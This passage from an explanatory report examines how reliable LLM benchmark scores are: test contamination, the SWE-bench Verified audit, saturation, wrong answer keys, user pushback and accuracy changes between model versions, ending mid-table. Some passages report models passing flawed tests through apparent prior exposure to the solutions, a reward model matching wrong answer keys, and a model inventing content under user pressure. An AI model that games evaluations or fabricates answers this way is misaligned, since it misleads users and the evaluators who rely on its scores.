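Wang and colleagues found a likely reason. The contaminated reasoning models had also become more confident on unseen questions of the same kind, by about as much as on the questions they had trained on, so confidence no longer separated the two groups of questions. They suggest that the models had learned how to solve such problems, not just memorized particular answers. If so, part of the higher score was a real improvement, at least on questions very similar to those in the test.

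Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about detection, and describe their method in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* as practical and accurate. It relies on how a model responds to a few examples from a dataset. If the dataset is unfamiliar, the examples usually raise the model's confidence on the rest of it, but if the model has trained on the dataset, they may lower that confidence. Even a perfect detector would only establish how many questions a model had seen. Correcting the model's score would also require comparing its accuracy on those questions with what it would have been without exposure.

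### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how contamination and faulty marking can affect the same record. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the project's code, then writes a fix, which must pass hidden tests. OpenAI released this version in 2024, after software engineers screened the problems, and it became a standard measure of progress in programming. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

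The company re-examined 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most often, the hidden tests required a detail that the description did not mention. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation" and would reject a correct fix that used another name. Other tests checked for faults that the description had left out.

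The 59.4% figure covers only problems that OpenAI had picked because a model often failed them, and flawed problems are likely to be among those, so it isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500, which is still well above the earlier estimate of 5–10% given in *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the test itself. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

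Flaws like these should lower scores, but some models passed anyway. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't mention. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django, the web framework involved, had added the parameter around version 4.1. That information could have come from Django's release notes, which describe the change, rather than from the benchmark.

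To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every problem, for up to 15 turns each. The models were GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the description. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Because GPT-5 could see the solutions, another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

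OpenAI gives no count of the leaked problems or estimate of the points they added, but it reports that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen. The best published score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, and the company concludes that such gains increasingly reflect exposure. If nobody could pass the 82 flawed problems without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%. A model with 80.9% would then have either solved about 97% of the remaining problems or passed some flawed ones by knowing what the tests required, which would support OpenAI's conclusion. The first explanation is also possible, since programming models had improved a great deal. Flawed tests lower the score and leaked solutions raise it, so 80.9% could be too high or too low as an estimate of how often a model can fix a new fault.

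### When overlap makes little difference

Some developers have removed the overlapping questions from their tests and found that scores changed little. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did this in *IronLLM* for a model that the carmaker Xpeng designed to run inside vehicles and robots. They searched for questions with similar meanings as well as matching words. On most benchmarks the score changed by no more than 2.5 points, and on several it rose slightly. They conclude that contamination had a limited effect on their results.

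The model has only 0.65 billion weights, and small models have less capacity to memorise. *MMBench-Live* (2026) cites a controlled study from 2025 in which even limited contamination raised scores significantly, especially for larger models. A difference of 2.5 percentage points can matter for a steadfastness policy, since a drop from 98% to 95.5% more than halves the odds of a correct answer.

A more general objection is that models forget the test questions they were trained on. *The Contamination Paradox* describes two findings that are hard to reconcile. The first is that scores rise with the size of the model and the number of copies of a test in its training data. The second, from Bordt and colleagues, is that leaked test questions have little or no effect on models trained on far more text than is most efficient for their size, as leading models commonly are. Wang and colleagues describe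 this work as showing that the inflation shrinks as training continues.

Timing may explain part of the conflict. Wang and colleagues added test questions late in training, and the higher scores lasted through the comparatively short training that followed. The effect of a question seen once, near the start of a very long training run, has much more time to fade. The number of copies probably matters too. If so, a well-known test reproduced on hundreds of websites is a greater worry than an obscure one on a single page, even if both add the same amount to an overlap count.

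Contamination can also raise every model's score without changing how the models rank. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) cites earlier work to this effect, and its own results support it. It measured how well 80 models predicted newly published text in July 2026, which few of the models can have trained on. The models that predicted technical text best also tended to score highest on MMLU (a rank correlation of 0.88). MMLU scores must therefore reflect some real differences in ability, although much of the agreement arises because larger models do better on both measures.

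If contamination added five points to every model's score, the ranking would stay the same, but every model that relied on its score would be overconfident.

### Rewritten tests

The most direct way to check a public test is to write an equally hard new one and see whether scores fall. In 2024, a group of researchers did this for GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems, by writing a matching set called GSM1k. *Excess Separability* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by up to 8 points and that several families of models did worse on the new problems at every size. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) puts the largest drop in that study at 13%. The leading models of the time showed little or no gap.

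Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's own problems tended to have larger gaps, which suggests memorisation, but the relationship explained only about a third of the variation (r² = 0.36). *Excess Separability* lists other possible explanations. The new problems may have been slightly harder in some way their writers did not notice, or models may have adapted to GSM8K's phrasing.

Later studies have found everything from small gains to large losses in accuracy. *VeRA* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and one rewritten version of each. Reddy M and Karmakar tested six older models on 100 MMLU questions, then on versions that described people and things instead of naming them. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with changes in percentage points calculated before rounding.

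| Study and test | Model | Original | Rewritten | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VeRA*, GSM8K | GPT-5 | 96.7 | 98.6 | +1.9 |
| *VeRA*, GSM8K | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.1 | 98.6 | +1.4 |
| Reddy M and Karmakar, MMLU | GPT-4o | 58.8 | 59.4 | +0.6 |
| Reddy M and Karmakar, MMLU | GPT-4o-mini | 52.9 | 49.0 | −3.9 |
| Reddy M and Karmakar, MMLU | DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7 | 61.5 | −6.2 |
| Reddy M and Karmakar, MMLU | Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1 | 62.5 | −14.6 |
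| Reddy M and Karmakar, MMLU | Qwen3-235B | 83.3 | 68.8 | −14.6 |

Scores on GSM8K probably rose because rewriting removed some faulty problems. The number of problems that both models got wrong fell from 28 to 10. This improvement could have hidden a small drop due to contamination. GSM8K is also very easy for such models. *VeRA* reports that fresh versions of problems from AIME, a much harder American maths competition, did show that models were familiar with the originals.

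The MMLU results need more caution. GPT-4o wrote the new versions, and it was the only model in the table that lost nothing on them. An indirect description is often harder to understand than a name, so a model that had never seen the originals might lose points too. The sixth model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 29% on the original questions, which is close to chance and implausibly low for a strong reasoning model, so the marking probably missed many of its answers. Reddy M and Karmakar also report a drop of 7.0 points averaged over models but 11.5 averaged over subjects, and the two should be nearly equal. Law scores fell by 19.8 points, one of the two largest drops, but that figure is based on about 17 questions.

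Rewording test questions can also miss contamination. In Singh's experiment, models kept nearly all of their unfair advantage when the wording changed, so a model might do equally well on both versions because it had memorised the underlying fact. Reworded tests are best at detecting models that have learned a question's wording. Testing whether a model can handle a new case requires a question with a new answer.

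### Why contamination can look like progress

Test makers often publish their questions so that others can check and repeat the results. The next model then trains on a newer copy of the web, which may contain more of the questions. Suppose a model's first version came out before the test did and scores 80%. The second version is no better at new questions, but it has seen 27.7% of the test and gets 98% of those questions right. Its score is 0.723 × 0.80 + 0.277 × 0.98, or 85%. A third version that has seen half the questions scores 89%. Over the three versions, the recorded odds of a correct answer have risen from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1, and a model that relied on this record would have become harder to correct with each version even though it was no more reliable.

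Xu and colleagues found none of GSM8K's problems in the Pile and 0.2% in DCLM-baseline, but 5.5% in a web crawl from early 2025. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the share rose from zero in the older collections to 0.9% in that crawl and 2.0% in the next. GSM8K's share fell to 0.8% in the second crawl, but developers combine many crawls, and a question is exposed if it appears in any one of them.

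Test questions can still get into training data after developers filter web pages. Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that people copy test questions into new datasets under other names. Developers also often train new models on the output of older ones, so a model could learn answers from a contaminated older model even if its developer never downloaded the test.

Contaminated scores may mislead the developer as much as everyone else. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the usual measurements during training look the same whether a model is improving or learning the test, because in both cases it makes fewer errors and its benchmark score rises. To tell the difference, the developer needs evidence from outside the training process, such as results on versions of the questions it has held back. Contamination can distort research as well as advertising. *Reasoning or Memorization?*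 (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a popular training technique gave different results on a public maths test and on newly generated calculations. The paper recommends that researchers use uncontaminated tests and, where possible, several families of models.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) concludes that contamination makes test scores improve at a different rate from the underlying skill. The difference need not be large. GPT-5 got 98.6% of the rewritten school maths problems right, so most of the long rise in GSM8K scores must have been real.

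### Tests that models have not seen

One remedy is to test models only on material that appeared after their training data ended. Tan and colleagues collect new fiction, news, scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and computer code for each round of their test. They acknowledge that a model may still have seen some of this text, because developers don't always disclose when their training data ends and new pages may copy old ones. Each collection also becomes less reliable as later models train on it. Because the test measures how well a model predicts text, it doesn't give the odds that an answer is right.

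A regularly refreshed test can supply unseen questions, but it takes continual work. Al-Lawati and colleagues add that refreshing makes scores difficult to compare over time, since a change may come from the model or from the new questions. In tax law, a model whose training ended last year will get questions about this year's rules wrong even if it reasons well about older law. A tester who wants to isolate contamination should therefore write new questions about old rules, inventing a different family and a different gift. Questions about future events give the strongest protection against contamination, since their answers do not exist yet and cannot leak.

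Private tests keep their questions unpublished. OpenAI recommends creating more of them, though it admits that this is expensive. It cites its own GDPval, for which professionals write tasks in private and trained reviewers judge the results. OpenAI suggests using SWE-bench Pro, a newer programming test, until better tests exist. The same search for contamination found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, and no model copied a complete fix.

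Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Al-Lawati and colleagues note that outsiders cannot easily verify results on a private test, and engineers found the fault in the "get_annotation" problem only because they could read the hidden test. Tests are also hard to keep private, because anyone who tests a commercial model on its company's servers has to send the company the questions and trust it not to train on them.

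Rewording old questions and deleting leaked ones take less work, but Al-Lawati and colleagues say that both tend to make a test easier or less useful, and that searches for leaked questions through trillions of words miss many copies. They propose publishing tests in a form that models can answer but not learn from. When a model reads a question, it converts the text into a large set of intermediate numbers. They argue that releasing some of those numbers instead of the words would let a model produce an answer but leave nothing suitable for training. The numbers are specific to one model, so every other model would need an approximate translation, and errors in that translation might lower its score. The proposal is not yet a working benchmark.

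The main obstacle to an accuracy record in a single subject may be the number of new questions it needs. Measuring an accuracy of about 90% to within three percentage points takes nearly 400 questions. Someone would have to write that many for each subject, such as tax law, and replace them once they leaked.

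## What a score near the ceiling can show

Even a test that no model has seen becomes less useful for comparing models once the best ones get nearly everything right. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are also near the test's ceiling. If the scores are that close but not near the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. A better model could still score well above five models stuck at about 40% on a hard test, but it would have almost no room to do so if all five were at 99%.

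### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index between 0 and 1. It depends on the best score, the fifth-best score and the number of questions. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, OpenAI's o3 came first with 99.2% and Claude Opus 4 came fifth with 98.2%. The calculation has five steps:

1. Take the gap between the two scores, which is 0.992 − 0.982 = 0.010.
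2. Replace the number of questions with its square root, the "effective" test size. For 500 questions this is 22.4.
3. Estimate the standard error of the gap, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would produce: √[(0.992 × 0.008 + 0.982 × 0.018) / 22.4] = 0.034.
4. Divide the gap by the standard error to get R = 0.30.
5. Calculate exp(−R²), which is 0.92.

Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "high" from 0.7 and "very high" from 0.9, so MATH-500 is very highly saturated.

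The second step treats a test of 500 questions as if it had 22, which makes the standard error nearly five times as large and the models look more alike. The stated reason is that benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the full sizes the largest tests would have tiny standard errors and hardly ever count as saturated. But a large test is meant to have a small standard error, so that it can detect small differences between models. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, has 1,000 questions and a gap of 3.9 points between first and fifth place. With this step, its index is 0.77, or "high". With the full test size, the gap is 2.9 standard errors, above the usual 1.96 threshold for statistical significance, and the index is practically zero.

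A larger standard error is partly justified, because public leaderboards often differ in how they run and mark a test, and the ordinary formula ignores this. But the square root multiplies the standard error by 4.7 for a test of 500 questions and by 10 for a test of 10,000, regardless of how the test was run and marked.

The labels are also unreliable when the index uses the full test size. MATH-500's index would drop to 0.14, or "low", even though a one-point gap on 500 questions could still be due to chance. Akhtar and colleagues report that using full test sizes leaves the benchmarks in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them keep the same label. The index is therefore better for comparing how saturated two tests are than for counting how many tests are saturated.

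### Results for 60 benchmarks

With the square root, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, including 14 that were very highly saturated. Using full test sizes could only lower these counts. Among benchmarks released within the previous 24 months, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. This trend was not statistically significant, but when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the benchmarks' properties together, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Test size has an effect partly because the formula includes the number of questions.

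The study found that public and private tests were about equally saturated, and it concludes that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation. Only four of the 60 tests were private, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. It is still plausible that secrecy makes little difference, because models can improve enough to saturate a private test even if its answers stay out of the training data.

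Many of the scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, so some of the results are probably out of date. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was one of the 60 benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. One such score doesn't make a test saturated, because the definition requires several top models to score about the same, but later models can score at most two percentage points higher.

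### Ranking models and measuring their accuracy

Saturation is a serious problem for someone choosing between models, because the test can no longer show which is best. But a saturated test can still correctly measure how often a model is right, which is what matters when the model is deciding whether to keep its answer. If five models each get 98% of new, correctly marked tax questions right, nobody can rank them, but each has odds of 49 to 1 of being right on questions like those. Akhtar and colleagues also note that saturation on a well-designed test may simply mean that models have mastered the task.

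Readers cannot infer the top models' accuracy from the saturation index. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, has an index of 0.99 although the top models score only about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues interpret as stagnation. LiveBench has a higher index than MATH-500, but the odds of a right answer are less than 4 to 1 on LiveBench and more than 50 to 1 on MATH-500. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the same index to different types of task. The highly saturated maths tests all had top scores near 100%. All but one of the writing tests were also highly saturated, but most writing tests had top scores well below the maximum.

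Majumdar argues that some tasks have a ceiling below 100% because the question does not determine the answer. If someone asks for a moving poem, the right response depends partly on the reader. On such a task, a user who disagrees with the model may not be correcting a mistake, and neither rule for handling pushback fully applies.

A score can also come from different settings than the ones a user has. Many models offer several levels of reasoning effort. Fortune (2026) quotes a disclaimer on OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra: "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". A user who gets a quick answer at low effort may therefore be using a less accurate system. Choosing the best of several results also favours lucky ones. Anka Reuel, a lead author of the saturation study, and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the model's more technical documentation did not always properly explain how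 OpenAI had run the tests.

### How precise a score of 98% is

Suppose a model gets 490 of 500 questions right. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 96.4% to 98.9%. Because odds rise steeply near 100%, this narrow interval puts the model's odds of being right anywhere between 26:1 and 91:1. A score of 80% on the same test has a wider accuracy interval, from 76.3% to 83.3%, but the odds are between 3.2:1 and 5.0:1, a much smaller range.

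Near the ceiling, the precision of the estimated odds of a correct answer depends mainly on how many mistakes the testers have seen. A score of 98% on 500 questions includes only ten mistakes. At 98% accuracy, testers would need about 4,000 questions to estimate the odds as precisely as they can with 500 questions at 80%. Even a perfect score on 500 questions is compatible with a true accuracy of about 99.2%, or odds of 130 to 1.

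This uncertainty doesn't always matter. If the model disagrees with a user who is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, it should keep its answer whether its accuracy is at the top or the bottom of the interval. But suppose the user only objects, and the model then abandons 2% of its right answers. If its accuracy is 96.4%, reconsidering raises accuracy as long as the model corrects more than 53% of its mistakes, which some models might manage. If its accuracy is 98.9%, reconsidering lowers accuracy even if the model corrects every mistake. The company therefore can't tell from the test whether the model should reconsider when a user objects.

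### Wrong answer keys

A larger test would narrow the interval, but it would not correct mistakes in the answer key. Suppose 3 of every 100 answers in the key are wrong and a model scores 95%. If the model answered those three questions correctly, the testers wrongly marked it down on each, and its real accuracy is 98%. If it gave the same wrong answers as the key, they wrongly gave it credit, and its real accuracy is 92%. The odds of a right answer could therefore be anywhere from 11.5 to 1 to 49 to 1, even before allowing for chance.

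The higher figure is more likely when the model and the test's writers make mistakes independently, because a wrong answer will rarely match the wrong answer in the key. The lower figure is more plausible if they both relied on the same mistaken website, or if the model has seen the key. With 3% of the key's answers wrong, a model that always gave the correct answer would score 97%. A score above that means the model has matched some of the key's mistakes, much as impossibly good results cast doubt on SWE-bench Verified.

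In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from 15 older benchmarks, most of them widely regarded as solved. They gave the questions to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model had apparently got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the key and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. In one GSM8K problem, for example, the number of cattle stalls changed from ten to twenty halfway through. They call the cleaned benchmarks "platinum" benchmarks, on which a reliable model should score 100%.

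The table shows the average number of mistakes that 24 models made before and after cleaning. The odds are calculated from those averages. SVAMP is a set of simple maths problems, HotpotQA tests reading comprehension, and the Winograd questions ask what a pronoun refers to.

| Test | Mistakes before | Mistakes after | Odds before | Odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 18.8 of 300 | 4.3 of 273 | 15 to 1 | 62 to 1 |
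| GSM8K | 10.1 of 300 | 5.2 of 274 | 29 to 1 | 52 to 1 |
| HotpotQA | 56.2 of 250 | 9.9 of 164 | 3.4 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| Winograd | 16.6 of 200 | 15.0 of 195 | 11 to 1 | 12 to 1 |

A model's original SVAMP score is far too low as an estimate of its ability, while its Winograd score is about right. So there is no standard allowance for bad questions, and it can't be calculated from the share of bad questions either. Vendrow and colleagues removed 26 questions from GSM8K, but the average number of mistakes fell by only about five. The models must have given the expected answer to most of the faulty questions, perhaps by guessing what the writer meant.

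The search for faults missed any bad question on which every model agreed with the key. Removing questions can also change what a test measures. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) warns that a filtered test may differ from the original in content and difficulty, and recommends repairing questions and testing every model again. Real users also often ask ambiguous questions, which makes a steadfastness policy harder to get right. The woman who asks about her father's $30,000 may not mention that she worked in his shop. A score on clear questions alone will tend to overstate how often the model is right about questions like hers.

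Later researchers have looked for faults statistically. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, estimated the ability of 114 models across seven benchmarks, then looked for questions on which more capable models were less likely to agree with the answer key. When the best models all prefer B and only weak ones choose A, a key that gives A is probably wrong. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong keys, according to another language model used to judge the answers. A mistake that all strong models share could therefore make a correct key look wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined statistical flags with expert review and found that no single method caught every invalid question in GSM8K.

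Some of the mistakes that Land and Bikel found came from older tests, such as GSM8K, whose questions test makers had reused without rechecking the answers. Two benchmarks that give a model similar accuracy scores may therefore share the same errors. Skywork-Reward V2, a model that rates other models' responses, even seemed to benefit from wrong answer keys. It matched 78% of the wrong keys they had detected, while similar models matched 38%. Land and Bikel suspect contamination or excessive tuning to the benchmark.

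Correcting an answer key can change the ranking of models as well as their scores. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) examined a test in which systems translate questions into database queries, and found only a weak correlation between the rankings before and after correction. For one system, CHESS, the corrections turned at least 26 apparent failures into successes and four apparent successes into failures.

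Marking can be wrong even when the answer key is right. An automatic marker may reject "five" if the key lists "5". *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) had a language model recheck the recorded mistakes of four models that answer questions about images. On one test, 28% to 48% of those mistakes were acceptable answers, and counting them as right raised the scores by 7.5 to 10.8 percentage points. On another test, at most 4% were acceptable.

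### Test questions and disputed questions

Even after a test has been cleaned of errors, a model's remaining mistakes may be concentrated in particular kinds of question. Vendrow and colleagues found that three models from 2024 and early 2025, when asked which of two events happened second, nearly always gave the first. All three were wrong on more than 85% of new questions of this kind, although they did well on most of the cleaned tests. If a user disputes one of those answers, a model that relies on its overall accuracy will be far too confident in it.

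An easy test can contain too few hard questions to reveal such weaknesses. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared 41 models on sorting users' requests by purpose. It defines saturation differently, as more than half of the models scoring above 80%. One test, SNIPS, met this definition, with 32 models above 80%. BLOOM-7B scored 91.4% on SNIPS but only 0.208 in the study's aggregate over all the tests. On several of the other tests, no model reached 80%.

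A model's test score can be correct and still overstate its accuracy on the questions that users dispute, because those may include a larger share of hard ones. Suppose that 90% of the questions on a tax test are easy, and a model gets 99.5% of the easy questions and 85% of the hard ones right. Its score is about 98%, or odds of 49 to 1 that an answer is right. If half of the questions that users dispute are hard, its accuracy on disputed questions is about 92%, or odds of 12 to 1. If all of them are hard, the odds are less than 6 to 1.

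Real conversations also differ from tests in form. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a manual check of 50 conversations. Most were about recommendations, feelings or opinions. Only 12 responses contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. The sample is tiny, but the high error rate may be partly because long responses make many claims. If each claim has a 98% chance of being right and errors are independent, a response with 20 claims has only a 67% chance of containing no error. So a user who objects to a response as a whole may be right even when the model's accuracy on single questions is excellent.

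The same study shows that a user's objection can be a poor guide to whether an answer is accurate. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept challenging the model until it invented something. Another dismissed accurate answers about Covid vaccines as propaganda.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) reports larger numbers from real conversations recorded between 2023 and 2025. When an assistant clearly disagreed with the user, 19.3% of users who replied pushed back if the assistant was right, and 23.8% if it was wrong. When the assistant had agreed with the user, the figures were 7.2% and 12.2%. People objected more often to wrong answers, but not by much. For a model with odds of 49 to 1 that an answer is right, these rates imply that an objection lowers the odds to about 40 to 1 after a disagreement, or 29 to 1 after an agreement. This assumes that the 49 to 1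 odds apply to the questions users actually ask.

The rates are uncertain because language models classified which of the assistant's positions were correct and which replies counted as pushback. When a different model labeled correctness in a smaller sample of disagreements, users objected to 13.8% of right answers and 26.6% of wrong ones. At those rates, an objection would lower the odds that the assistant's answer is right from 49 to 1 to about 25 to 1.

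In many experiments on pushback, a language model plays the user, which could make objections seem more informative than they are. Huang tested this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. After a disagreement, the simulated user pushed back 21.1% of the time when the assistant was right and 48.8% when it was wrong. It even corrected opinions it was supposed to hold. A company that relied on this simulation would make its model give in too easily to real people.

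A test built from real complaints would better suit a steadfastness policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes a set of conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. The August version of GPT-5.6 Luna made over 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult medical, legal and financial questions, but only about 30% fewer on the reported conversations. If both error rates had started at 10%, the odds of a right answer would have risen from 9:1 to at least 24:1 on the difficult questions and to about 13:1 on the reported conversations.

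OpenAI chose these conversations because models were likely to fail on them, and it warns that the error rates do not represent normal use. The rates also do not show how often a model is right when a user objects. To estimate that, OpenAI would have to collect objections of every kind, including mistaken ones, and have experts check the answers.

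## What changes when a new version replaces the old

Even a new, correctly marked test measures only the version that answered it. If a company replaces its model without repeating the tax test, the new version may rely on an accuracy figure that is too high for it, even if it is better overall.

### Positive and negative flips

If the old version answers 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no tax questions correctly and the new version answers 830 of the same questions correctly, the new version may have kept every right answer and added 30, or it may have lost 50 and gained 80. A question that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong is called a negative flip, and the reverse is a positive flip.

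Suppose the old version got 800 of 1,000 questions right, and the new version gets 50 of those 800 wrong. Those 50 are negative flips, but researchers use the name "negative flip rate" for two different figures. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides the negative flips by all 1,000 questions, which gives 5%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by the 800 questions that the old version got right, which gives 6.25%. Someone who relied on a right answer from the old version needs the second figure, because it is the chance that the new version gets the same question wrong.

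Flips that cancel out do little harm to a record for a whole subject. Here the model would put its odds of being right at 4 to 1 when they are 4.9 to 1. The harm is greater if the losses are concentrated in one kind of question. Suppose the old version got 80 of 100 questions about gifts right, and the new version gets 25 of those wrong but 5 of the other 20 right. The new version then gets 60 right, so its odds of being right about the $30,000 from the woman's father are only 1.5 to 1, although its accuracy in tax law has risen.

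The old version's answers can also help estimate whether the new version is right. The two versions disagree on 130 of the 1,000 questions, and the new one is right on 80 of those, or 62%. When they agree, they are right on 750 of 870, or 86%. If the company still had the old version and found that it answered the woman's question differently, the new version should be much less confident in its answer than its overall accuracy suggests.

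### Equally accurate models with different mistakes

A model's mistakes can change even if its developer changes nothing on purpose. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and training images but different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If the first classifier was right and the second wrong on half of those images, replacing the first with the second would produce a negative flip rate of 5.2% and no change in accuracy.

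Yan and colleagues also propose a relative rate, which divides the rate of negative flips by the rate expected if the two versions made mistakes independently. In the tax example, independent mistakes would produce 0.80 × 0.17, or 13.6% negative flips. The actual 5% is 37% of that, so the versions share many of their mistakes.

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, found similar losses in language models. They trained two generations of Meta's Llama on the same multiple-choice task, HellaSwag. Accuracy rose only from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of the questions were negative flips, which the old model got right and the new one got wrong. Between Microsoft's Phi 1 and the far better Phi 1.5, only 2.5% of the questions were negative flips. They conclude that smaller gains in accuracy come with more negative flips. Part of the difference arises because Phi 1 had few right answers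 to lose. Of the questions the old model got right, the new one got 14.1% wrong for Llama and 7.6% wrong for Phi.

They also tried to prevent these losses by training an adapter for the new model. Wherever the adapted model predicted the wrong next word, the training pushed it towards the old model's output, and elsewhere towards the new model's. For Llama, this cut negative flips from 10.3% to 6.1% of questions. But the adapter also raised accuracy to 79.5%, which reduces mistakes of every kind. The relative measure fell from 52% to 41%, so about half of the reduction in flips came from higher accuracy.

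### Separating real changes from chance

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same version can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. A single answer from each version therefore can't show whether anything has changed. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) addresses this by adapting the Reliable Change Index, which psychologists use to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error would explain.

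Cacioli took 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. There were 500 each in physics, law, psychology and economics. Four small open models with 7 to 8 billion weights answered every question ten times. They formed two pairs, Llama 3 and its minor update Llama 3.1, and Qwen2.5 and its successor Qwen3. The calculation has five steps:

1. For each question and version, find the share of the ten answers that were right.
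2. Split the ten answers at random into two groups of five and measure how well one group's results predict the other's across all the questions. Repeating this 1,000 times, with a correction for the smaller groups, gives a reliability *r*. For Llama 3 it was 0.973.
3. Calculate each version's measurement error, which is the standard deviation of its shares multiplied by √(1 − r). The errors were 0.058 for Llama 3 and 0.062 for Llama 3.1.
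4. Combine the two errors by taking √(0.058² + 0.062²), which is 0.085.
5. Divide the change in a question's share by that figure. A result above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement, and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration.

If Llama 3 got a question right five times out of ten and Llama 3.1 got it right seven times, the index is 0.2/0.085, or 2.4, and the question counts as improved. The table shows the results for all 2,000 questions as percentages. Churn is the share of questions that changed reliably in either direction.

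| Update | Accuracy | Improved | Deteriorated | Churn | Subject that lost ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 37.0 to 38.6 | 11.0 | 10.3 | 21.3 | Physics |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 44.9 to 47.7 | 15.3 | 12.7 | 28.0 | Law |

Qwen3 gained 2.8 points overall but got worse in law, where it improved on only four questions for every five on which it declined. Llama 3.1 got worse in physics, where it improved on about two questions for every three on which it declined. Both models gained in the other three subjects. A law firm that adopted Qwen3 because of its higher total would have got a slightly worse model for legal work, and the higher total would have been a poor reason for the model to hold firm on law questions.

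These ratios don't show how many points of accuracy either model lost. Cacioli also found that accuracy tended to rise on questions the old version usually got wrong and fall on those it usually got right. Much of that is unavoidable, since accuracy on a question that a model always gets right can fall but not rise. This effect doesn't explain why accuracy fell in physics for one pair and in law for the other, although the link between subject and change was weak in both pairs.

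The index is also too lenient on questions a model is unsure about. It applies one margin of error to every question, including the many that a version always gets right or always gets wrong, where chance plays no part. If both versions get a question right exactly half the time, their results in ten attempts each will differ by two or more about half the time, and the index will report a reliable change. Cacioli reports that separate margins for different levels of difficulty produced an even larger number of reliable changes, which is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic.

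The paper's counts for Llama are also inconsistent. The churn of 21.3% corresponds to 426 changed questions, but elsewhere the paper gives 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations, or 591 in all. That would make the churn about 30%.

As a check, Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and counted the apparent changes. Qwen's 254 losses were below 299, the number that only 5% of shuffles exceeded, so Cacioli concludes that shuffling alone could produce them. But each shuffle appears to have moved a question's ten answers together. If so, a changed question would still count as changed and only the direction would be random, so a typical shuffle would count about half of Qwen's 560 changes, or 280, as losses. This baseline can test whether gains outnumber losses, but not whether the losses are real.

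### Evidence from frontier models

Cacioli left open whether the best commercial models change in the same way. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three successive OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) the same 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a change in accuracy on a question as reliable only if it was at least 20 percentage points and passed a statistical test that allowed for the large number of comparisons. They also shuffled individual answers between versions, and in at least 95% of shuffles no question met both conditions. Their evidence that accuracy changed on individual questions is therefore much stronger than Cacioli's.

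The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, and the percentage of questions on which results changed reliably. SuperGPQA covers graduate-level knowledge, Omni-MATH contains olympiad mathematics problems, and IFBench tests whether a model follows exact instructions.

| Test | Update | Change in accuracy | Improved | Deteriorated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
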